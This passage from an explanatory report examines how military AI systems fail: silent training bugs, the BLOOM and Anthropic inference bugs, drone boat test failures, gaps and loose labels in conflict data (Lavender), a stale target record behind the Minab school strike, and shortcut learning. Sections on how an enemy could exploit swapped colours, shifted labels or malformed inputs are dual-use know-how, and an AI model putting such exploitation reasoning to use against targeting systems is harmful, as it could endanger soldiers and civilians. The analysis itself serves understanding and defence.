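| Wrong tensor shape | Tensors and inputs | 21 | 5 |
| Wrong input shape for a layer | Tensors and inputs | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong preprocessing | Training | 2 | 15 |
| Poor network structure | Model | 1 | 15 |
| Not enough training data | Training | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels | Training | 1 | 12 |
| Wrong API usage | API | 10 | 0 |

The two sources probably differ so much because an array of the wrong shape usually stops the program with an error message, which a developer can paste into a forum, while a silent bug produces no message. A list based only on public bug reports would therefore understate silent bugs. The counts also cover only the faults people mentioned, so they don't show how common each fault is in finished systems. Humbatova and colleagues deliberately left out ordinary programming mistakes, although 97 of 100 items in an early random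 sample were unrelated to using the frameworks. A military AI program probably contains many ordinary bugs besides the ones in the table.

In a follow-up survey of 21 other developers, 86% had encountered preprocessing faults and 67% had encountered wrong tensor shapes. Most of those who had dealt with wrong shapes said the fault took little effort to fix. A program can also have several faults at once. A digit recogniser in the collection used by *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) had the wrong loss function, the wrong activation function, and a poorly chosen step size and number of training rounds, so correcting any one of them might have changed little.

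More recent research also covers the software and hardware beneath the developers' own code. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 cases in which training went wrong without an error message and the cause was later found. The cause lay in the users' own code in 32% of cases, the framework in 32%, mathematical operations in 12%, hardware in 12% and the compiler, which translates code into faster instructions, in 8%. A contractor that checked all of its programmers' code would still have missed about two thirds of these causes. That share is probably lower in training projects generally, because 70 of the 88 cases came from GitHub issue pages, where people report problems with the libraries.

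Faulty hardware can produce the same symptoms as a silent bug. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes GPUs that passed general stress tests but computed wrong results on particular training data, often because they had aged. A diagnostic system at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, handled 40 such incidents.

### Four silent bugs

Take the vehicle detector whose field program swaps red and blue. The effect is easiest to calculate for a toy version that judges each square of the image by colour alone:

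z = 20 × (red − blue) − 1

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here red and blue are the average brightness of each colour in the square, from 0 to 1, and *p* is the probability of a military vehicle.

| Vehicle | Red | Blue | p, correct order | p, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olive army truck | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Grey van | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Blue civilian lorry | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.98 |

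At a threshold of 0.5, the bug makes the detector miss the army truck and mark the civilian lorry. No error message appears, because the swapped image has the right size and contains only valid values. The test score also stays high if the developers test with the training program, which reads the colours correctly. A trial flight over grey concrete would reveal little. A real detector also uses shape and texture, so it would lose less accuracy than the toy detector, which would make the bug harder to notice.

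A developer interviewed by Humbatova and colleagues had loaded data with the colour channels in the wrong position in the array, and said, "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did". In a case that Jiang and colleagues studied, a training program enlarged images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of 224 by 224, which mainly wasted time. If the program used in the field made this mistake but the training program did not, trucks would appear to the detector 4.6 times as long as those in its training images. Another bug, in the code that prepares images for the Pixtral model, passed on only the first image of each batch. With batches of 32, this would leave 97% of the images out of training.

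Shifted label indices can make a correct model give wrong answers. A classifier outputs a number, and a separate list turns that number into a name. Suppose the developers extend the detector to four types of vehicle, sorted alphabetically: ambulance (0), bus (1), lorry (2) and tank (3). Later someone renames "tank" to "armoured vehicle" and retrains the model. The new order is ambulance, armoured vehicle, bus, lorry, but the field program still uses the old list. It displays armoured vehicles as buses, buses as lorries and lorries as tanks. Both lists have four entries, so every number still has a name and the program runs normally. A test that compares only the numbers will also miss the error.

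A related bug can occur in the code that trains language models. The model is trained to predict the next word, so the code must shift the text by one place to produce the labels. Without the shift, the label at each position is the word the model has just read. The model learns to copy that word, and the loss falls almost to zero, which a developer may mistake for rapid progress.

Test data can leak into the training data when developers make altered copies of images before splitting them into training and test sets. Suppose they make five versions of every aerial photograph by flipping, cropping or brightening it, and then put a random 20% of all the versions into the test set. The chance that the other four versions of a test image are also all in the test set is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so about 99.8% of the test images have a near-copy in the training set. Splitting the photographs before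 making the versions avoids this. The leak barely changes the model, but it inflates the test score, which can hide the model's other flaws.

The fourth bug is caused by rounding when developers store numbers with fewer digits. Between 0.5 and 1, a common 16-bit format called bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/256, so it rounds any probability above about 0.998 to exactly 1. If an air defence system has a threshold of 0.999 and estimates a probability of 0.9985, it should hold fire, but rounding raises the estimate to 1, so it fires. Rounding can also stop a model from learning. If a parameter equals 1 and training tries to reduce it by 0.001, the result rounds back to 1, however often the computer repeats the step. To prevent this, careful teams keep a more precise copy of the parameters. Rounding can also undermine a formal proof that a model is safe, if the proof assumes exact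 arithmetic.

A compiler can introduce a bug into code that is correct as written. In one PyTorch case, the compiler kept a fast version of the training step and was meant to build a new one whenever conditions changed, but one check was missing. If a developer ran the model once without updating it, the parameters could then stop changing while the training program kept running.

### TrainCheck and the BLOOM bug

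Developers usually watch the loss and accuracy during training, but these can look normal while a bug damages the model. This happened in 2022 with BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. It was too large for one GPU, so its developers split it across many. Several GPUs held copies of the same small layers, and these copies should have stayed identical. A bug in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, limited the size of the updates to these layers on the first GPU only, so the copies diverged.

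The developers noticed the bug by luck after 10 days, while investigating another problem. The full training run used 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Jiang and colleagues variously say the repair took 4, 9 and 12 days. When they reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the mismatched copies raised the model's loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

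Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that detects training errors by checking for broken rules rather than bad scores. It first records runs of example programs known to be correct and infers which rules hold in them and under what conditions. Then it checks those rules while another model trains. For example, copies of the same layer on different GPUs must match, and the update step must change the parameters. TrainCheck can also require a program to clear the previous gradients before computing new ones, or to return as many images as it received. A run on only two GPUs was enough for it to learn the rule that BLOOM's training broke.

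The researchers reproduced 20 real cases of silent failure in training. TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one training step of the bug taking effect. Methods that monitored the loss, accuracy and size of the updates detected two, and tools that check array shapes detected one. In the BLOOM reproduction, the bug took effect in the second step and TrainCheck reported it in the third. TrainCheck identified the exact cause in 10 of the 18 cases and came close in the other eight. It also helped find six previously unknown bugs in widely used libraries.

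The 90% detection rate may not hold for all silent bugs, because the researchers chose cases they could reproduce, and six of the 20 came from the collection they had studied while designing TrainCheck. The tool is not meant to catch poor choices, such as an unsuitable loss function. In one of the two cases it missed, training stopped early because the program had miscounted the steps, and in the other, a bug corrupted the saved copy of the model. TrainCheck also checks only training, so it would not find the swapped colours in the detector's field program.

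Some mistakes are easier to catch before training begins. *torchtest2* (2026) describes checks for this, including one that compares the first loss with its expected value. An untrained vehicle detector should output probabilities near 0.5, which gives a loss of about 0.69, so a first loss of 5 would suggest a bug. But such tools are not yet routine. In *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) write that monitoring of AI training lags behind its importance, though they have an interest in saying so because they are also promoting a tool.

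### Three inference bugs at Anthropic

Bugs in the software that runs a finished model can be just as hard to find. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), by the US company Anthropic, describes three bugs that worsened the answers of its language model Claude in August and early September 2025. This is the company's own account, but it is unusually detailed.

| Bug | Began | Symptoms | Fix or rollback |
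|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from one model, Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in program code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | Likeliest next word sometimes dropped | 4 and 12 September |

A workaround for another bug had been hiding the compiler bug. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and choosing at random among the likely ones. Some parts of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could differ on which word was most likely, and that word was sometimes dropped from the choice. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that this would expose the compiler bug, which was in a shortcut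 for finding the most probable words. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same question could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because the scores were noisy. The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On a 1,000-question test where the model normally gets 80% right, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. The bug would lower it by only 0.64 points, even if every affected request failed. After a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers, the affected share reached 16% in the worst hour. If all of those requests failed, the score would fall by nearly 13 points, but only in a test routed the same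 way as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which kept its test scores up. The bugs affected different platforms at different rates, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 12 September that engineers had identified the root causes. That was 38 days after the first bug appeared and about 18 days after the other two. Bugs in a specialist military tool might take longer to diagnose, because fewer users would report them and secrecy could keep engineers from seeing the faulty outputs, much as privacy rules did at Anthropic.

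### The drone boat test of May 2025

Much less has been made public about military systems. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch a group of drone boats running Lattice, autonomy software made by the US company Anduril. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a potential hazard to other vessels. Personnel worked through the night, towing boats to shore until 9 a.m.

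Accounts differ on how many boats stopped. The Journal's text, as excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, says the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats and seems to imply that all of them idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, summarising the same report, says over a dozen idled. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril's reply mentions several vessels towed to shore. The most natural way to reconcile these accounts is that 30 boats took part and some of them stopped.

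In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately. They also complained of security and safety violations and of misleading guidance from Anduril. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril attributed the towing to a software fault that it fixed before testing resumed, and said that large exercises combining systems built on different assumptions are the right place to find such problems. It called the reported failures a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. This is a reasonable defence of testing, but a low failure rate does not address the sailors' complaint about the company's conduct.

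None of these accounts identifies the rejected inputs or the faulty code, so the test is weak evidence about learned models. The sailors' reference to configuration suggests an ordinary software fault. The bug was also visible, because the software stopped when it received inputs it could not accept. Stopping is often the safest response, but less so for boats drifting near other vessels.

Reuters reported that during a test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and a second ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. An earlier accident involved autonomy software from another contractor, L3Harris. According to Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled*, a drone boat's autonomy mode somehow switched on while the boat was still tied to its towboat. The software required the drone boat to stay 80 metres from all other objects, which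 the rope made impossible. It swerved back and forth and capsized the towboat, throwing the towboat's captain into the water.

The Navy has continued to use Lattice. Sandboxx reports that drone boats running it struck a retired warship during the RIMPAC exercise in 2026.

### Which bugs an adversary could trigger

An adversary can exploit a bug only if they can influence the conditions under which it causes harm. The BLOOM bug, the unused Pixtral images and the compiler fault that stopped a model from learning all took effect on the developers' computers before deployment, so an enemy in the field cannot switch them on or off. Such bugs only degrade the model, although this may also make it easier to fool.

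An opponent can exploit the swapped colours, however, because it chooses the colour of its own trucks. Even without knowing about the bug, it could paint vehicles different colours and watch which ones drew fire. Shifted labels can also be exploited, since a force that learns its armoured vehicles appear on the enemy's screens as buses has a reason to drive them openly.

Bugs that depend on batch size are harder to exploit. An attacker who sends many requests to a shared server might influence how it batches them, but Anthropic's engineers struggled to reproduce their compiler bug, and an attacker would have less information. Security holes in model-serving software are more dangerous because they can give an intruder control of the server.

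If a system stops whenever it receives an input it cannot accept, an enemy who can send it such an input, perhaps a malformed radio message or a false position signal, can choose when it stops. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone did this to the boats in May 2025. Removing the input check would let bad data through unnoticed. A better design might ignore the suspect input, continue briefly on the last good one, and then return to base, but an enemy who can keep sending bad inputs would still end the mission.

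## Missing, mislabelled and outdated data

A bug-free training program still learns whatever its data contain. Data can misrepresent the world because some situations are missing, because people attached the wrong labels, or because the world has changed since the data were recorded. Gaps and wrong labels usually cause harm during training. Outdated records can also cause harm years later, when a system that works correctly uses them during inference.

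### What conflict data leave out

Armies cannot collect data on a war before it starts, so they rely on exercises, test ranges and earlier wars, where the terrain, weather and vehicles are often different. They usually have the fewest photographs of the enemy's newest equipment. Once fighting begins, smoke and damaged sensors degrade the data, and the enemy hides its vehicles or sets out decoys. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) explains that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop and test it. Conflict makes all four conditions hard to meet, so the system may not perform in the field as it did in tests.

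He calls the resulting failures "known unknowns", because they are certain to happen but nobody can say in advance what they will be. That sounds paradoxical, but a standard statistical tool, the Good–Turing estimate, shows how both can be true. Suppose a team has *n* images and sorts them into kinds of scene, such as "fuel truck under netting, snow, dusk". If n₁ of these kinds appear exactly once, then

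P(next scene is of a kind missing from the data) ≈ n₁ / n

With 10,000 images and 500 kinds that appear once, this estimate is 5%. A drone that examines 100 scenes will meet at least one unfamiliar kind with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. We can use the data to estimate roughly how often unfamiliar kinds will appear, but not to identify them. The estimate assumes that the field offers the same mix of scenes as the collection. In a new region, or against an enemy who adapts, unfamiliar kinds will appear more often. The earlier result about birthdays that appear once in a language model's training text uses the same idea.

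An unfamiliar scene does not always cause a failure, since a model may cope with a new combination of familiar things. Large conventional programs also fail in ways nobody foresaw, so Holland Michel probably goes too far when he says in a UNIDIR press release (2021) that autonomous systems are unique in having failure modes that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". But a typical recogniser has an extra weakness. It must choose from a fixed list of classes, and its probabilities across the list add up to 1, so it labels an unknown vehicle as one of those classes, sometimes with high confidence.

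In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to Military Times. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data. He told Defense One that the program had been trained on one sensor's angled view of a single missile, and then had to find several missiles in another sensor's view from almost directly above. With the earlier penalties of 80 for a false shot and 20 for a miss, the program would fire at its stated confidence of 0.9, but if the true probability is 0.25, firing has an expected penalty of 60 and holding fire has one of 5.

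The Maven Smart System is an intelligence and targeting platform that the US company Palantir built for the Pentagon. According to Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software has changed since, but the figures show how much average accuracy depends on the test conditions. For example, if a fifth of the test images came from bad conditions and Maven identified 30% of those correctly, its accuracy in good conditions must have been 67.5%. In a winter campaign where 70% of the images came from bad conditions, the same software would then be right only about 41% of the time.

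Conflict data are no longer scarce everywhere. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, had gathered 2 million hours of video from drone crews since 2022. The frames used to train South Korea's Cheongeom missile would fill less than ten hours of video. But OCHI's footage comes from one war, and only from places where a drone flew and its video link held, so heavily jammed areas are probably underrepresented. If a tank's camouflage fools the people who label the video, the model learns to ignore tanks hidden that way. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because of camouflage.

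Developers can try to fill gaps with synthetic data, in this case computer-generated images. The US Air Force Research Laboratory has published a collection that pairs real radar images of ten military vehicles with simulated ones. Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, trained recognisers on only the simulated images and tested them on the real ones. Differences between the simulated and real images caused serious difficulties at first, but the researchers reached over 95% accuracy after changing the training methods.

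That is a good result for vehicles whose shape the simulator's builders already knew, but it is little evidence of performance on equipment or camouflage that nobody on the team has seen. Synthetic images can even hide a gap. If the team in the example above added ten synthetic variants of every scene, no kind of scene would appear only once and the estimated gap would fall to zero, yet the drone would meet unfamiliar scenes about as often as before.

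### Lavender and the meaning of a label

People who label data apply a definition, even if they never write it down. For the vehicle detector, somebody has to decide whether an army ambulance counts as a military vehicle.

Random slips do less damage than one might expect. If labellers swap a share η of the labels at random, a model with plenty of data learns

p(learned) = (1 − η) × p + η × (1 − p)

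instead of the true probability *p*. With η = 10%, a true 0.6 becomes 0.58 and a true 0.4 becomes 0.42, so decisions at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. A strict threshold fares worse. The learned probability can never exceed 0.9, so a weapon with a threshold of 0.99 would never fire. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous, because extra data only make the model more certain of them.

The best-known military example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers described it in interviews for *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said the system rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects in the first weeks of the war.

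A person who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training examples reportedly included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom this person did not regard as militants. He warned that this made the system more likely to select civilians by mistake.

In a hypothetical example, the training data cover 800 fighters, 200 civil defence workers and 10,000 other people. A certain pattern of phone calls occurs among 10% of the fighters, 90% of the civil defence workers and 1% of everyone else.

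| Label for civil defence workers | "Operatives" with the pattern | "Civilians" with the pattern | Learned probability of "operative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operative | 80 + 180 = 260 | 100 | 72% |
| Civilian | 80 | 180 + 100 = 280 | 22% |

The calls are the same in both rows. Under the looser definition, an ambulance driver who makes similar calls also scores 72%, although nobody labelled ambulance drivers as operatives. According to one of Abraham's sources, the number of people marked also changed with how broadly officers defined a Hamas operative, and a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence staff.

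The reported error rate of about 10% came from a manual check of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. At that rate, it had wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. If the sample contained 400 people, sampling error alone would be about three percentage points either way, so the true rate could be from 7% to 13%. The rate would also change if officers raised or lowered the threshold for marking someone after the check.

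The 10% is a share of the people marked, unlike the false alarm rate used earlier for air defence. Gaza had roughly 2.3 million inhabitants, so wrongly marking 3,700 of them gives a false alarm rate of about 0.16%. A developer who quoted only the smaller number would make the same list sound far safer.

The error rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. According to Abraham, they looked for affiliation with Hamas, so their correct results might have included a civil defence worker on its payroll. If 15% of the 9,000 "correct" cases in every 10,000 were civilian employees like this, another 1,350 people would not be fighters, and the error rate would be 23.5%. Nobody has published the real share. The error rate also does not directly give the number of deaths, because the military did not attack everyone on the list, and strikes on homes also killed relatives and neighbours.

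Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. This can show that a woman now uses a suspect's phone, but it cannot distinguish a fighter from a male civil defence worker.

In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and neither the training data nor the sample is public, so outsiders cannot determine which account is correct. Even if the military's description is right, the problem of definition remains, because someone has to decide who enters a database of operatives.

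### The school in Minab

A label can be right when somebody enters it and become wrong later. If a site's use changes with probability *h* each year, a record that is *t* years old is still right with probability (1 − h)^t. If one site in a thousand changes each year, about 10 of 1,000 records will be wrong after ten years, and a reviewer who rechecked 50 of the 1,000 records at random would have about a 60% chance of finding no errors. If one site in a hundred changes each year, about 96 of the records will be wrong after ten years.

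On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays CNN reporting that satellite images show the school and the base inside one compound in 2013 and a fence between them in 2016. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that describes a later image, in which the site had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings by 2018. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but US databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

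An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, this tool was not linked to the official target database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times without updating its record, so for more than six years one American system had the correct information while another kept the old classification.

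Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, leaving planners only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. The New Indian Express describes what happened next, based on Bloomberg's reporting. The site's record went into Maven, a system that combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps planners rank targets. Maven's output listed the school as a recommended target for the first day. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout.

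Reviewers are unlikely to catch a mistake if the file contains no hint of it. If five reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of catching a wrong record, only about 3% of wrong records get past them all. But if the file contains no hint of the mistake in 80% of cases, about 81% get through, and adding reviewers can't bring that below 80%. The Decoder notes that the imagery was reportedly seven years old. It is also unclear whether US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used target vetting, an optional process for checking the intelligence behind a target. Staff cuts had reduced the command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and according to Torpey no member of such a team reviewed the site before the launch.

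Maven also reduced the work that went into each target. In an interview clip included in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months. This time, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By his figures, and assuming twelve-hour days, the work per target fell from at least 50 hours to about five minutes. Sankar was promoting his product, so the numbers are rough. Some of the lost hours were surely clerical, but in others somebody might have looked up the address.

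Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. Iranian state media initially reported at least 175 deaths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), while Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. A UN communication in July also mentioned 168, though not as a final count, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission's figure of 157 is probably the best available, because it comes from an investigation independent of both governments and is close to the prosecutor's.

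### Stale data, training errors and the dispute over blame

One way to tell stale input from a training error is to ask which correction would have prevented the mistake. If someone had changed the Minab record to "school", Maven would presumably not have recommended the site as a military target, even without any retraining. Retraining its models on better images would have left the record wrong. The public evidence therefore points to stale input. It would have been a training error if, for example, an image recogniser had classified a current picture of the playground as a parade ground, but nobody has reported such an error.

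The dispute is about what the software contributed beyond the bad record. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven. Torpey writes that some users expected it to flag outdated records or contradictory intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

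Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who blame the people who compile target lists. They say the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while a fixed site like the one in Minab would have come from a list that analysts built over decades. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

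The two accounts can both be true. Analysts may have put the site on the list years ago, and Maven may then have moved it into the first day's strikes. Albergotti wrote in March, six months before Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. His point about an internet search applies only to a system designed to run one, and Palantir's statement implies that Maven was not meant to find such mistakes. After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This shows that the check was technically feasible, but does not prove that Palantir had promised it earlier.

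The best-supported reading is that people left a false record in place and Maven quickly passed it on in a form that looked authoritative. Leaving out a check on the age of records was arguably also an error of formulation. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that former officials think the AI systems largely did what their makers programmed them to do. Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat, told O'Connor that the military uses them mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Deleting a doubtful target works against that aim because it reduces the number of targets.

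The old classification may not have been the only reason for the strike. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission concluded the United States had also relied, without proper verification, on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The mission called the attack indiscriminate and a war crime, and judged the failure to update the intelligence to be more than negligence. Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility, although The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

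The Pentagon's full report could settle much of this, but there was still no news of its release in early December 2026. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that it had been nearly complete for several months and that officials intended to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

### What an enemy gains from bad data

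An enemy can exploit gaps in the data by trying paint or netting that the training images probably lack. The same trial and error would work against the detector's swapped colours.

Loose labels can also help the people a system is meant to find. If fighters learn which phone habits raise suspicion, they can change them, while civilians with similar habits have no reason to. Suppose a system marks 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. If half of the other 9,000 change their behaviour enough to drop off the list, the share of people on it who are wrongly marked rises from 10% to about 18%, even though the model has not changed.

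An enemy can exploit outdated records by moving. A headquarters that leaves its old building is safer for as long as the database shows its old address, and the attacker wastes missiles or kills whoever has moved in. A force can also occupy a former clinic that the database still lists as protected.

Giving every record an expiry date would limit both problems, but analysts would have to recheck thousands of sites that have not changed. The Decoder mentions a less laborious idea from targeting experts, which is to compare the records automatically with public services such as Google Maps. That might well have exposed the mistake in Minab. But an enemy can edit public maps to label a barracks as a school, so a mismatch should prompt a person to check a recent image before anyone strikes the site or removes it from the list.

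## How training hides flaws behind good test scores

A model can learn the wrong thing even from correct, up-to-date data. If nearly all the military vehicles in a collection of photographs stand on sand, then sand is a useful clue for labelling those photographs, and the model will learn to use it. The clue also raises the model's score on a test that uses more photographs from the same collection, so the flaw shows only when the vehicles are on other terrain.

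### What the average loss leaves open

As with the vehicle detector, training minimizes the average loss over a sample of labelled images. Developers then test the model on images they set aside at random. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this test as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the same source. The contract does not specify which features of the image the model must use.

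Suppose a model classifies vehicles as military or civilian, and half of them are military. A vehicle's shape indicates the right class 90% of the time everywhere. The background (desert for military vehicles, anything else for civilian ones) indicates the right class 99% of the time in the training and test images, but only 50% of the time in the field, where both kinds of vehicle drive through deserts and towns. The table uses the same loss function as the vehicle detector and assumes that errors in the two clues are independent.

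| What the model uses | Average loss in training | Test score | Score in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.325 | 90% | 90% |
| Background | 0.056 | 99% | 50% |
| Both, with the best weights | 0.039 | 99% | 50% |

A model that relies on the background scores 99% in testing but 50% in the field. Using shape as well lowers its loss but doesn't change any of its decisions. By Bayes' rule, the background multiplies the odds by 99 and the shape by only 9, so when the two disagree, the model follows the background with about 92% confidence (odds of 11 to 1). In the field, the background is usually misleading when the two disagree, so the model is right in only 10% of these cases.

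A feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the field is called a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a medical case that, unlike the story of the tank recogniser that learned backgrounds, is documented. A model for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous. Patients who have not yet seen a doctor have no such marks. More photographs of the same kind would not have helped, because ink would have predicted cancer in those too.

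### Equal scores, different models

In the vehicle example, training selects the shortcut because it scores better than shape. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, in which many models have about equally good test scores but behave differently in the field. If better cameras made shape 99% reliable, a model using shape and a model using background would both score 99% on the test. In the field, the shape model would still score 99% but the background model would score 50%, and the developers would get whichever one training happened to produce.

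A small formula shows why. Let each clue be 1 if it points to "military" and 0 if it does not, and let the model compute

score = w₁ × shape + w₂ × background

If the two clues agree in every training image, any pair of weights that adds up to 1, such as 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 each, gives the same scores and therefore the same loss. Only images in which the clues disagree, such as a tank on grass, could distinguish between these weights. A network with hundreds of millions of parameters has far more combinations of weights that fit its training data equally well.

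Small random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters, can then determine which model training produces. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in such choices and ran stress tests on them, each examining one property. A stress test might add noise to images, compare accuracy between subgroups, or check whether changing one detail of an image changes the answer. They tested models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and in every field they found models with similar ordinary test scores but different stress test results. This variation indicates underspecification, because a structural failure would be expected to make identically trained models go wrong in the same way.

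In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications*, a paper about US defence purchasing, Novak (2021) cites one of these experiments. Fifty versions of an image recogniser all did well on the ordinary test, but their stress-test results varied widely. Some that coped with pixelated images did poorly on high-contrast ones, and Novak warns that a single model may be unable to pass every such test. The experiments used civilian tasks, so the variation may be larger or smaller for military ones. But a buyer who requires only a good score on the ordinary test would accept all fifty versions. If the contractor later retrains the model from a new random start, even on the same images, a field trial of the old version is weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

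D'Amour and colleagues found that pushing models towards the right features need not lower their ordinary test scores. That makes underspecification easier to correct than a structural failure. In the first version of the vehicle example, switching to shape lowers the test score by nine points, and a contractor who is paid for that score has little reason to switch.

### When the field changes

A shortcut does no harm while the data a model receives in use resembles its training data. It can cause errors when the two differ, which is called distribution shift. Novak describes three kinds. The inputs may change, as when snow covers the ground. The mix of correct answers may change, as when a unit moves from a front line to a road where most vehicles are civilian, which is the base-rate problem again. Or the relationship between input and answer may change, as when a militia starts using white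 pickup trucks, which only farmers had owned before.

The right fix depends on which of these has happened. Snow requires new images. A new mix of vehicles may require only an adjustment to the model's probabilities, but after the militia switches to pickups, the old labels are misleading. Novak writes that performance often declines gradually and recommends regular retraining. But an enemy can cause a shift overnight, and regular retraining may then be too infrequent.

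The experimental US Air Force recogniser from 2021 failed after a change in its inputs. Its accuracy after the change was 25%. The reported 90% was the program's own confidence, not its accuracy before the change. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program did well in perfect conditions, but gives no score for them and no number of images. The article also calls the change "subtle", although a new sensor and a new viewing angle are a large change for a recogniser. Nobody has said which features the program used, so it may have learned a shortcut or may never have seen a missile from above.

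### Maven from Somalia to Ukraine

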